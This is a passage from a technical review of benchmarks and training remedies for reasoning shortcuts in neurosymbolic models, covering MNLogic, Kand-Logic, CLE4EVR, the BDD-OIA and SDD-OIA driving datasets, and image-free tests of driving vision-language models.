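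Bortolotti and colleagues used about 80% of the possible strings for training and kept the rest for the out-of-distribution test. This test doesn't expose any of the seven shortcuts, because an even number of flips preserves the parity of every string. A new rule can expose them. On their poster, they replace XOR with AND for a model that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. Given two zeros, this model reports two ones and wrongly answers "true". Annotating three of the four positions in a single image would also remove the shortcuts, because the number of flips must be even and the fourth position then follows.

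Bortolotti and colleagues also trained a plain network and a concept bottleneck model, whose label scores are harder to interpret. The plain network had a label accuracy of 98% but a label F1 of only 0.60. With equal numbers of odd and even strings, 98% accuracy would give an F1 of about 0.98, so the test was probably unbalanced, even though the generator is supposed to balance it. The concept bottleneck model reached 95% accuracy, yet a linear layer that receives four separately read bits can classify at most 11 of the 16 strings correctly, or 69%. An unbalanced test could explain this too, as could a final layer more powerful than the one the paper describes. DeepProbLog's result is more reliable because its label F1 was 0.99.

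### Kand-Logic

Kand-Logic is named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky. Each input consists of several figures, and each figure contains several objects, which are squares, circles or triangles colored red, yellow or blue. The ready-made dataset has three figures per input and three objects per figure, with 4,000 inputs for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

Within a figure, the three colours can be all the same, all different, or two the same and one different, and so can the shapes. By default, the label is positive if all the figures have the same colour pattern or all have the same shape pattern.

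The designer can change the number of figures, the number of objects, the available colours and shapes, and the rule. The rule consists of one formula that applies to each figure and another that combines the results. The designer can also restrict which combinations occur in training. The ready-made dataset has no out-of-distribution test, so users who want one must generate it.

Colour and shape have the same role in the default rule, so a model can swap them without changing any label. For example, it can predict red for squares, yellow for triangles and blue for circles, and also predict square for red objects, triangle for yellow ones and circle for blue ones. The table uses two figures per input for brevity.

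| | Figure 1 | Figure 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | Red square, red circle, red triangle | Blue square, blue circle, blue triangle | Positive: one colour in each figure |
| Model's report | Red square, blue square, yellow square | Red circle, blue circle, yellow circle | Positive: one shape in each figure |
| True objects | Red square, red square, red circle | Red square, red circle, blue triangle | Negative |
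| Model's report | Red square, red square, blue square | Red square, blue square, yellow circle | Negative |

If the designer changes the rule to "each figure has only one colour", the first input is still positive, but the model detects three colours in each figure and outputs "negative".

The model can also rename the colours or the shapes, because the rule depends only on which objects match. There are six ways to assign the colour names, six ways to assign the shape names, and two choices for whether colour and shape are swapped, so at least 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 maps give perfect labels, even if training contains every possible input. A designer can reduce the number of shortcuts by breaking this symmetry. Using a rule based only on colour patterns prevents the swap, and adding a second label for whether a figure contains something red fixes the meaning of "red".

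### Results on Kand-Logic

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five models on the ready-made dataset in 2024. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Model | Input to the network | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | One object at a time | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | One object at a time | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Concept bottleneck model | One object at a time | 0.36 | 0.59 |
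| Plain network | All figures at once | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Network using CLIP features | All figures at once | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The first three models had an easier perception problem because the researchers had already cut out and rescaled the objects. They still had low concept scores, apart from the concept bottleneck model, which received some concept annotations. If a model learned one of the 72 maps at random, it would get a third of the colours and a third of the shapes right on average. Random guessing would give the same result, so we can't tell from a concept score near 0.33 which of the two happened.

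DeepProbLog probably went wrong in another way in some runs. Its collapse score implies that it used about three of the nine combinations of colour and shape, whereas each of the 72 maps uses all nine. A network that reported each object's colour correctly but derived the shape from the colour would use exactly three. It would miss every input in which only the shapes match. If the objects are drawn at random and the labels are balanced, its label F1 would be about 0.79. DeepProbLog's average was 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some runs could have been like this. Such runs would not count as reasoning shortcuts, because their predictions don't fit the labels.

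The network using CLIP features has the largest gap between the two scores, but the gap is weak evidence that its concepts are bad. Its concept score comes from TCAV, which checks whether a push towards a concept such as "red" would raise the output. In Kand-Logic, that depends on the other objects, because more red raises the output if it completes a match and lowers it if it breaks one, whether or not the object is already red. In the plain network, TCAV scored between 0.31 and 0.34 at all seven layers, including the first, where colour should still be easy to read, so I think the probe failed here. The label score of 0.99 shows that the network can recognise matching patterns, but we don't know whether it also identifies each object's colour and shape.

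The concept bottleneck model learns better concepts because the researchers gave it 20 annotated examples, which covered red, squares and circles. It can identify triangles by elimination, but it can still swap blue and yellow. A model that swapped those two colors and read everything else correctly would have a concept F1 of 0.67, not far above the concept bottleneck model's 0.59.

Its labels are poor because its final layer has to learn the rule and, as the paper describes it, can only add up weighted evidence. That isn't enough to check whether two objects match. Suppose each object is red or blue, with weights r₁ and b₁ for the first and r₂ and b₂ for the second, and the layer answers "match" when the total exceeds a threshold t. It then needs

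r₁ + r₂ > t and b₁ + b₂ > t for the matching pairs,

r₁ + b₂ < t and b₁ + r₂ < t for the others.

Adding the first two conditions gives r₁ + r₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2t, and adding the last two gives the opposite, so no weights satisfy all the conditions, even if the model predicts every concept perfectly. The concept bottleneck model had a label F1 of only 0.36, compared with 0.33 for a model that gives the same answer to every input on a balanced test.

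Results from 2025 suggest that the concepts themselves are easy to learn. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, DeepProbLog trained on labels alone again had a concept F1 of 0.25. It reached 0.94 with a modified network and nine annotated images, and 0.91 with an ordinary network first trained on those images and more than 150 altered copies of them. Either method raised the scores of Logic Tensor Networks and the Semantic Loss from about 0.2 to at least 0.9. Both networks could recognise the drawings, so the low scores without annotations reflect missing information about what the concepts mean.

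The same paper also tested what happens when some concept values have no annotated examples. DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell to 0.65 with one value missing and 0.42 with two. With one value missing, the remaining annotations should still rule out all of the 72 maps except the intended one. If the model knows red, yellow and all three shapes, the remaining colour name must belong to blue. The drop to 0.65 therefore suggests that training failed to use information the task provides.

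### CLE4EVR

CLE4EVR renders three-dimensional scenes of objects that vary in shape, colour, material, size, position and rotation. By default, the label is positive if at least two objects have the same colour and the same shape. The designer can change this rule, set the minimum and maximum number of objects, and choose the available attributes. The paper gives ten shapes and ten colours in its main text but nine shapes and eight colours in its description of the generator, so a designer should list the values explicitly.

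*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* introduced the task in 2023 and illustrates its main shortcut with a simplified version, in which the model only has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. The objects are grey or red in the first set of images and green or blue in the second. A model can read green as grey and blue as red without making an error, because no image combines colours from both sets. It would then wrongly report a match if shown a green object with a grey one.

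With the full rule, the designer can create a similar merger by withholding the right images. To force a model to distinguish red from blue, the training set needs an image in which a red and a blue object have the same shape and no two objects match completely. For example, the correct label for a red cone beside a blue cone is negative, but a model that merges the two colours treats the cones as identical and outputs "positive". If the training set contains no such image for red and blue, the merger causes no training errors, and the designer can put the cones in the out-of-distribution test. Ten colours make 45 pairs, so the designer can allow or prevent 45 mergers.

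Even when training covers all colours and shapes, a model can swap the names of colours, or of shapes, without changing any label. For example, if it classifies every red object as blue and every blue object as red, all matches stay the same. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, ways to assign the names. Bortolotti and colleagues overlook these renamings when they write that the only shortcuts left after such training are those that assign one object's attributes to another. A question about a particular colour can expose a renaming, but no withheld scene can do so under the original rule.

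The designer also chooses whether objects may hide one another. If one of two matching cones is completely hidden, the label is positive although the image shows no match. This violates the first assumption behind the counting methods. It is safer to measure shortcuts without occlusion first. If a second test adds occlusion and keeps everything else the same, any further drop in accuracy comes from perception.

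CLE4EVR resembles two older datasets. CLEVR tests whether models can answer questions about rendered scenes, and CLEVR-Hans adds misleading cues to such scenes to create input shortcuts. For example, if every large cube in one class were grey during training, a model could rely on that colour, and test images with cubes of other colours would expose the shortcut. In CLE4EVR, by contrast, a model can look at the right objects and apply the right rule but still mislabel the objects' attributes. Both older datasets usually come with full concept annotations, and training with these would hide whether a model takes reasoning shortcuts when it doesn't have them.

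### Choosing between the three tasks

The three tasks differ in what the designer can fix in advance.

| Task | What the designer controls | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| MNLogic | Number of bits, formula, strings in training | How many shortcuts a random formula has, and whether every bit matters |
| Kand-Logic | Figures, objects, colours, shapes, rule, combinations in training | Whether a network keeps colour and shape apart |
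| CLE4EVR | Objects and their attributes, rule, combinations in training, occlusion | How a network finds the objects and in which order it reports them |

MNLogic is the best choice for studying the effect of the rule, because the digits are easy to read and a designer can count the shortcuts of a small formula exactly. Kand-Logic is better for testing whether a model separates two properties of the same object. CLE4EVR also requires the model to find the objects, which makes its concept scores harder to interpret. A model that reads two objects correctly but lists them in the opposite order gets a low concept score, even though the order does not affect the rule.

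The evidence from trained models is also uneven. The 2024 comparison of five models did not include CLE4EVR, and there appear to be no newer results for four-bit XOR. The 2026 solver experiments in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* covered CLE4EVR and a reduced Kand-Logic but used no trained models. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that researchers have also found reasoning shortcuts in SatNet, which does both perception and reasoning on its internal representations and has no separate stage for applying stated rules.

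## Driving tests built from real and rendered street scenes

The example of the self-driving car that reports pedestrians as red lights simplifies a real research task. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset made from dashcam videos. Xu, Yang and colleagues took five-second clips from a larger public collection and kept those with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five other vehicles. The model sees only the last frame of each clip. The dataset has 16,082 frames for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

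Paid online workers marked which of four actions were possible in each scene: moving forward, stopping or slowing down, turning left and turning right. Turning includes changing lanes, because the original videos contain few turns. The workers also marked which of 21 explanations applied, such as a red light or a solid line on the left. Researchers studying reasoning shortcuts use these explanations as yes/no concepts.

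Xu and colleagues asked which actions were possible, because the driver's own choice is a poor label. Sensor data from 11,236 training images in the original collection show 6,773 cases of driving forward, 4,258 of stopping, 111 of turning left and 94 of turning right. A model that never predicted a turn could therefore be right 98% of the time.

For their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues added rules that connect the concepts to the actions. The table puts them in words.

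| Action | Any one of these is a reason for it | Any one of these prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Green light, moving traffic to follow, clear road | A reason to stop |
| Stop | Red light, stop sign, or an obstacle (car, pedestrian, rider or other) | |
| Left | Left-turn lane, green light for turning left, car in front turning left | No lane, an obstacle or a solid line on the left |
| Right | The same on the right | The same on the right |

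A model can confuse any of the six reasons for stopping, or report every left-turn lane as a green light for turning left, and its actions will still be correct.

### What real footage leaves to chance

A designer who works with real footage can only choose from scenes that a camera happened to record. The 16,082 training images can cover at most 0.8% of the 2.1 million combinations of concepts, although many of those combinations are impossible because, for example, a light can't be red and green at once. To test whether a model confuses pedestrians with red lights, the designer needs scenes in which a pedestrian is the only reason to stop. Such scenes may be scarce because people often cross while cars have a red light.

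According to Xu and colleagues, a pedestrian is a reason for stopping in only 163 images in the dataset, which would leave about 33 for the test set. But the same table lists 5,255 images for riders, which seems implausible for city scenes that average eight pedestrians each. Some rows may be in the wrong order, so a designer should recount the concepts from the data files.

The annotations also leave out some of what is visible. Xu and colleagues wanted explanations for actions, so a pedestrian standing on the pavement would not count. A network that reported every visible pedestrian would therefore get a low concept score even if it took no shortcut.

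The problem is more serious for left turns, most of which have no annotated reason. The table lists 5,064 left turns, not counting lane changes, but the three reasons for going left appear only 1,404 times in total (154, 885 and 365). Even if no image had more than one of these reasons, at least 3,660 of the turns, or 72%, would have none. These counts come from the same doubtful table, but they fit the finding by Marconato and colleagues that the annotations often mark the concepts needed for a left turn as absent.

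Suppose a scene has a left-turn lane that the annotations omit. A model that recognises the lane is marked right on the action but wrong on the concept. A model that has learned to reproduce the annotations, and obeys the rules, gets the opposite marks. The action and concept scores can therefore move in opposite directions even if neither model has taken a shortcut. Changing the rule doesn't fix this, because the correct actions under a new rule have to come from the same annotations.

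Papers don't always use the same images. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removes duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, which leaves 11,300 of the 22,924 images. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 22,835, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

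### What DeepProbLog learned from the dashcam images

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues ran DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA with and without concept annotations. They compared it with a network trained only on the annotated concepts, applying the rules to its predictions afterward, and with a concept bottleneck model that can also use extra unnamed concepts. The scores are average F1 multiplied by 100.

| Model | Trained on | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
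|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog | Actions and concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept network plus rules | Concepts | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra concepts | Actions and concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Anyone choosing between the two versions of DeepProbLog by label score would pick the one with much worse concepts. That version's concept score also had a standard deviation of 6.2 points over ten runs, compared with 0.1 for the version trained on both. We would expect large differences between runs if different runs end up with different shortcuts.

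Part of the 21-point gap reflects how well each version agrees with faulty annotations, not the shortcut. The label scores point to the same problem. If the annotations and rules were right, the concept network should have gained from its better concepts, but its label score is 6.6 points below that of DeepProbLog trained on actions. The confusion matrices are better evidence of shortcuts, because scattered annotation errors can't explain why DeepProbLog gave all the scenes for a certain action the same concepts.

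In the 2020 experiments by Xu and colleagues, concept annotations instead improved label predictions. Their network's average label F1 rose from 63.2 to 71.8 when it also learned the explanations, and its F1 for left turns rose from 41.9 to 63.0. That network predicts actions and explanations side by side, so it can predict a left turn without giving a reason. DeepProbLog has to derive the turn from its concepts, so learning a wrong annotation can make it predict the wrong label. A newer image network wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't correct the annotations.

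### How SDD-OIA makes a scene

Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA in 2024 as a synthetic replacement for BDD-OIA. It has the same actions, concepts and default rules, but a program makes the images:

1. The program samples the actions that should be possible, with equal probabilities so that the labels are balanced.
2. It picks concepts that imply those actions.
3. It picks objects that show those concepts and places them on a grid representing a crossroads.
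4. It renders the view from the car with Blender, a 3D graphics program, at 469 by 387 pixels.

In the paper's example scene, the car may go forward because the light is green and the road is clear. It may also turn right because the right-turn lane is clear and has a green light. The left-turn light is green too, but the car may not turn left because there is no left lane.

This order lets the designer set how often each action occurs and, separately, which reasons lead to it. For example, a network might report pedestrians as red lights. If 98 of every 100 stop scenes contain only a red light, one contains only a pedestrian and one contains both, the network fails in two scenes when the test switches to the ambulance rule. With a mix of 40, 40 and 20, it fails in 60. Both mixes contain the same number of stop scenes, so balancing the labels alone doesn't guarantee a sensitive test.

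The designer can also hold chosen combinations out of training for a separate test. The task meets both assumptions of the counting methods because the generator places objects so that every concept is visible from the car, and the concepts uniquely determine the actions. The default rules are still as ambiguous as those of BDD-OIA.

The ready-made version has 6,820 images for training, 1,464 for validation, 1,464 for ordinary testing and 1,000 for out-of-distribution testing. Its training set is less than half the size of BDD-OIA's, but each image has concept annotations taken directly from the program.

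### The ambulance experiment

Bortolotti and colleagues used the 1,000 out-of-distribution scenes to test what happens when an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency. As printed, their new rule for stopping reads:

(not emergency ⇒ original rule) and (not emergency ⇒ alternative rule)

This can't be what they intended. It applies both rules when there is no emergency and no rule when there is one. Without an emergency, a red light would require the car to stop under the original rule and allow it to continue under the alternative. The second "not" is almost certainly a misprint, and the rule should be:

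(not emergency ⇒ original rule) and (emergency ⇒ alternative rule)

The rules for turning left and right change in the same way. The printed formula would produce different labels, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the formula in the released code.

The table gives the averages over ten runs.

| Model | Concept F1 | Label F1, old rule | Label F1, ambulance rule | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
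| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Plain network | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Network using CLIP features | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The drops in score for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are the easiest to interpret, because these models can apply the new rule without retraining. If DeepProbLog predicted the concepts correctly, it would score 1.0 under both rules. Its score of 0.80 under the old rule means that some concept errors already led to wrong actions. The further drop of 0.18 is consistent with a reasoning shortcut, in which some concept errors don't lead to wrong actions under the old rule but do under the new one.

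However, the new test also uses different scenes, which may contain combinations of concepts that the models never saw in training. The paper gives no concept scores for these scenes, so some of the fall could come from poorer recognition of the concepts. Applying the new rule to the 1,464 ordinary test scenes would avoid this problem, and the program could compute the new labels without rendering anything.

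Logic Tensor Networks' performance fell less than DeepProbLog's, even though their concept score was slightly lower. The ambulance rule depends mainly on a few of the 21 concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians, so scoring those concepts separately would be more informative than averaging all 21.

The other three models have the old rule in their weights, and Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain how they gave these models the ambulance rule or say whether they retrained any part of them. "Emergency" isn't one of the 21 concepts, so the image doesn't show which rule applies. If these models kept the old rule, the drops in their scores would mostly measure how often the two rules disagree.

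If both networks had kept applying the old rule to the new scenes, their scores should have fallen by similar amounts, because they scored similarly under that rule. Instead, the plain network's score fell by 0.46 and that of the network using CLIP features by only 0.09. The plain network probably also had trouble with the unfamiliar scenes, since it was trained on 6,820 images, whereas CLIP had already been trained on a large collection. The plain network's results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.19 under the new rule.

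If the network using CLIP features did keep the old rule, its score of 0.81 means the old answers were still right for most of the test. DeepProbLog had the new rule and scored only 0.62. So a model can do better by ignoring a new rule than by applying it to wrong concepts, and a high ambulance score isn't proof of good concepts. To separate these effects, researchers should report what a model that followed the old rule perfectly would score on the same scenes. They should also score each model there under the old rule, to show how much of the drop in score comes from the images.

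The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts, helped by about 700 annotated examples that covered red lights and pedestrians, but it scored lowest under both the new rule and the old one. Bortolotti and colleagues again attribute the low old-rule score to the model's simple final layer. Replacing that layer with the stated ambulance rule would show whether the model's concepts are any better in practice. These 2024 results appear to be the only ones for the ambulance experiment.

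### Driving questions with the images removed

Since 2024, much driving research has moved to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. These models don't apply a stated rule to a fixed list of concepts, so researchers usually look for input shortcuts instead. If a model gives the same answers without the images, it must be getting them from the wording of the question or from general knowledge about traffic.

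In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, a test with 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs based on the earlier DriveLM dataset. They tested 12 models with clean images, with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur and camera failure, and with completely black images.

In DriveLM, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour, so a model could score well by always choosing it. Xie and colleagues first resampled the questions to balance the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers on the resampled questions.

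| | Movement of another road user: clean / black | Own car's behaviour: clean / black |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 / 59.5 | 25.5 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 / 56.5 | 30.0 / 23.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 / 58.5 | 36.5 / 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 / 50.0 | 32.5 / 33.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 / 34.5 | 33.5 / 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 / 17.5 | 26.5 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 / 23.5 | 23.0 / 36.5 |
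| Humans | 93.3 / not tested | 69.5 / not tested |
| Random guessing | 33 | 25 |

On questions about other road users, the first four models lost at most 2.5 points when the images were blacked out. The questions helped the models by naming the camera and the object's position in its image. Xie and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2-VL's answers without images varied with these details. The other three models lost between 20 and 37 points, so the images did affect their answers.

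The questions about the car's own behaviour are less informative. Most models scored close to random guessing even with clean images, so their scores could not fall much when the images were black.

Open-ended questions have an additional problem, because another language model grades the answers. GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. General advice like keeping a safe distance scores well on such questions because it is sensible in almost any scene, so a high grade doesn't show that the model used the images.

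Damaged images gave a similar result. On questions about the car's own behaviour, the graded score for humans fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's went from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o's steady score isn't good evidence of robustness, because it scored just as high on black images. When the question mentioned the damage, however, most models' accuracy fell, and some answered that they couldn't tell what an object was doing. That is the right response to an unreadable image, but it is scored as an error. Refusals could also explain why Phi-3 scored well below random guessing on black images.

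The way Xie and colleagues chose questions may have made GPT-4o seem less reliant on the images than it is. They favoured questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, reasoning that the image must then contain enough information. But GPT-4o could have answered some of them without the image, so this selection may have favoured questions that are easy to guess. Selecting questions that people can answer with the image but not without it would avoid the problem.

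### Newer driving tests

The models tested in DriveBench are now well behind the best available, and there appears to be no published rerun with the leading models of 2026. However, work from 2026 shows that the problem with the questions remains. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) at the self-driving car company Zoox trained a vision-language model on multiple-choice driving questions written by a program, in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*. The model then scored 66.9% above random guessing without seeing any images.

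Here, the model learned in training how the wording of the options gives away the answer, whereas most models in DriveBench had no special training on driving questions and had to guess from general knowledge. Kulgod and colleagues removed the link between these wording patterns and the correct answer, and changed the training schedule so that the model had to use the images. Its score without images fell to 2.9% above random guessing.

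A low score without images shows that the text no longer gives away the answers, so the model must be using the images if it scores high with them. But it could still be using an input shortcut in the picture. For example, it might predict that a car will turn left because of the lane it is in, even though the car's right indicator is on. To detect this, a designer could change the indicator and keep the lane the same, which is easy in a rendered scene but hard in dashcam footage.

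*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a vision-language model for driving, criticises many existing tests for comparing an answer's wording with a reference answer, which rewards a model for learning the style of the training data. The report instead uses a language model as judge and adds a test of driving decisions with expert annotations. A judge can recognise a correct answer in different words, but DriveBench shows that it can also give good grades to answers from a model shown only black images. A benchmark scored by a judge therefore still needs a test without images.

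These tests can also help explain why driving systems fail. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main obstacle is shifting from perception to reasoning, particularly in rare situations and in interactions with other people. That may be true of complete driving systems, which have several sensors and specialised detection software. When a vision-language model gives a wrong answer, the answer alone doesn't show whether perception or reasoning failed. In DriveBench, questions about the movement of other road users require little reasoning, yet the models in the table answered at most 60% of them correctly, compared with 93% for people.

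### What rendered scenes can tell us about real driving

Rendered scenes are good for showing that a shortcut is possible. If a wrong concept map fits every combination in a rendered training set, it also fits a real training set with the same rules, unless the real data contain extra combinations that rule it out.

Rendered scenes also help find the cause of a failure, because the designer can change one thing at a time. Adding a pedestrian to an otherwise identical scene shows whether the pedestrian changes the model's concepts. In real footage, scenes with a pedestrian usually differ from scenes without one in many other ways too.

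These tests can't show how often a shortcut would cause harm on real roads. SDD-OIA makes all actions equally common, although real drivers rarely turn, and its designer sets how often a pedestrian appears without a red light. The fall of 0.18 for DeepProbLog is therefore specific to one mix of scenes. To estimate how often an ambulance would make the same mistake, researchers would need to know how often each combination occurs on its routes.

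Good results on rendered scenes don't guarantee good recognition on the road either. SDD-OIA shows a crossroads with simple 3D models and keeps every relevant object in view, while real pedestrians may be behind a van or hard to see in the rain. BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA both use single images, although some driving questions depend on movement. Xie and colleagues found that people and models often need several frames to tell whether a car is turning, and they removed many such questions from DriveBench.

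DeepProbLog's concept F1 was about 0.3 below its label F1 on both real scenes (0.39 and 0.71) and rendered ones (0.49 and 0.80). But there is no SDD-OIA result for the same network trained on all the concept annotations, so we don't know how high its concept F1 could have been. The generator already supplies those annotations, so this is the easiest missing experiment to run.

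## Comparing training methods meant to prevent shortcuts

A designer who knows which wrong concept maps fit a task can use the task to test remedies as well as models. The designer works out which maps a remedy should exclude, trains models with that remedy, and checks what they learn. Several remedies that should work in theory have failed this check.

### Processing each object separately

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested separate processing on two tasks with exhaustive training data: the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits. The table shows how many of the 30 near-optimal models per method had learned a shortcut. It repeats the addition results given earlier and includes the parity results.

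| | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, bits processed together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, digits processed together | 97% | 83% | 100% |
| Either task, processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the parity task, the networks received the true bits instead of images, so poor perception can't explain why they learned the wrong concepts. In the addition task, networks trained with the Semantic Loss learned the intended digits in 17% of runs. Since about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit the labels, training clearly doesn't pick among them at random.

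As explained earlier, separate processing removes the shortcuts from parity only if the number of bits is odd and one network reads them all.

Processing objects separately needs no extra labels, but it requires dividing the input into objects first. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that for street scenes this takes either hand-drawn boxes, which are rarely available, or an object detector, which makes its own errors.

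### Single and combined remedies on MNAdd-EvenOdd

Separate processing isn't enough on MNAdd-EvenOdd, which trains on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs. As shown earlier, 36 readings of the digits fit its sums, each shifting the even digits by some amount u and the odd digits by v. The 2023 experiments added three more remedies.

Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, that must redraw the image from the reported digits and some variables for handwriting style. Perfect reconstruction would rule out mergers and leave only the two one-to-one readings, the intended one and the one that shifts every digit by five.

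The entropy remedy discourages a model from overusing a few concept values. It averages the model's predictions over many images and adds the penalty

1 − (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> H(p(C<sub>i</sub>)),

where k is the number of concepts, p(Cᵢ) is the average prediction for concept i, and H is its entropy, scaled so that a uniform distribution scores 1. The penalty is zero only if the model uses all values equally often. On MNAdd-EvenOdd this should also leave the two one-to-one readings. If some concepts really are rare, however, the penalty pushes the model away from the truth.

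Concept labels tell the model what some of the digits are. According to *Right for the Right Reasons*, the 2023 experiments labelled the 4s and 9s. Reading 4 correctly makes u zero and reading 9 correctly makes v zero, so these labels should remove every shortcut.

The table gives the F1 scores for sums and digits, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten runs.

| Added remedy | DeepProbLog: sums / digits | Semantic Loss: sums / digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums / digits |
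|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
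| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The results for concept labels alone are the most surprising. No shortcut fits both the sums and the labels, yet DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks misclassified nearly every digit, including the 4s and 9s they had labels for. Tuning probably contributed, because the researchers chose settings, such as the weight of each loss term, by how well the models predicted sums on validation data. That score can be just as high when the model misclassifies the digits, so selecting on it doesn't favor a weight that makes the model fit the concept labels.

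Reconstruction failed for a different reason. When *Right for the Right Reasons* repeated these comparisons in 2025, models trained with reconstruction alone had a concept collapse of 0.70, which means they used only three of the ten digits. The proof that reconstruction prevents this collapse assumes that the style variables carry no information about the digit. In practice, they probably carried enough for the decoder to draw the right one.

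Entropy and concept labels work well together for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks because entropy discourages mergers and the labels then distinguish the intended reading from the shift by five. With entropy alone, DeepProbLog's score on the sums rose from 85 to 98, but it still misread almost every digit, so the sum score by itself would wrongly suggest that entropy had fixed the model.

No combination of methods prevented shortcuts in models trained with the Semantic Loss, whose best digit score was 61.5. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the extra neural layer that predicts the labels. That layer can learn the correct sums whatever digits the model reports, which also explains why the label score never fell below 99.

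On real dashcam images, the entropy penalty raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4 to 48.1 without concept labels, and its label F1 from 71.4 to 72.1. The confusion matrices showed that the model still predicted the same combination of concepts for many scenes. When training already used concept labels, adding the entropy penalty raised concept F1 by only about one point.

The 2026 overview also describes contrastive learning, which targets mergers without using a decoder. It trains the network to give the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. There is no proof that it reduces the number of shortcuts, and a careless alteration can do harm. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9, so the network would be trained to give both digits the same concepts.

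### Training on two tasks at once

The 2023 experiments compared each label alone with both labels together on the small task with sums and products. The table again gives F1 scores for labels and digits, multiplied by 100.

| Trained to predict | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
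| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Training on both fixed all three methods, including the Semantic Loss, without reducing label accuracy. In the earlier example, products left one of the four digits undetermined. Reading the other three correctly would give a digit score of about 75, close to the scores of the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

A second task requires a second label for every training image. If a person has to read the digits to work out their product, they could record the digits themselves instead. A second task therefore saves work only if its labels come from another source, such as a different sensor or existing records. The designer also has to find a second rule that excludes the remaining shortcuts, and can check this by counting the shortcuts left before anyone collects the labels.

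### Comparing images with labelled examples

*Right for the Right Reasons* proposes a method that needs only a few concept labels. It replaces the network's usual output layer with a comparison to labelled examples, as follows:

1. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. For each concept, the method averages the embeddings of its labelled examples. This average is the concept's prototype. With one example per concept, the prototype is that example's embedding.
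3. For a new image with embedding z, the probability of concept c falls with the squared distance to its prototype m<sub>c</sub>:

p(c | image) = exp(−‖z − m<sub>c</sub>‖²) / Σ<sub>c′</sub> exp(−‖z − m<sub>c′</sub>‖²)

4. Training adjusts the network so that the resulting concepts satisfy the rules on images without concept labels. If a concept has spare labelled examples, the network also has to classify those correctly.

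Suppose an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for 4 and 3 from the prototype for 9, and the other prototypes are far away. The model gives 4 a probability of about 0.88. To learn a shortcut that classifies every 4 as a 9, the network would have to place other 4s near the labelled 9 and away from the labelled 4. That is difficult because the same network embeds the labelled 4, which looks much like the other 4s.

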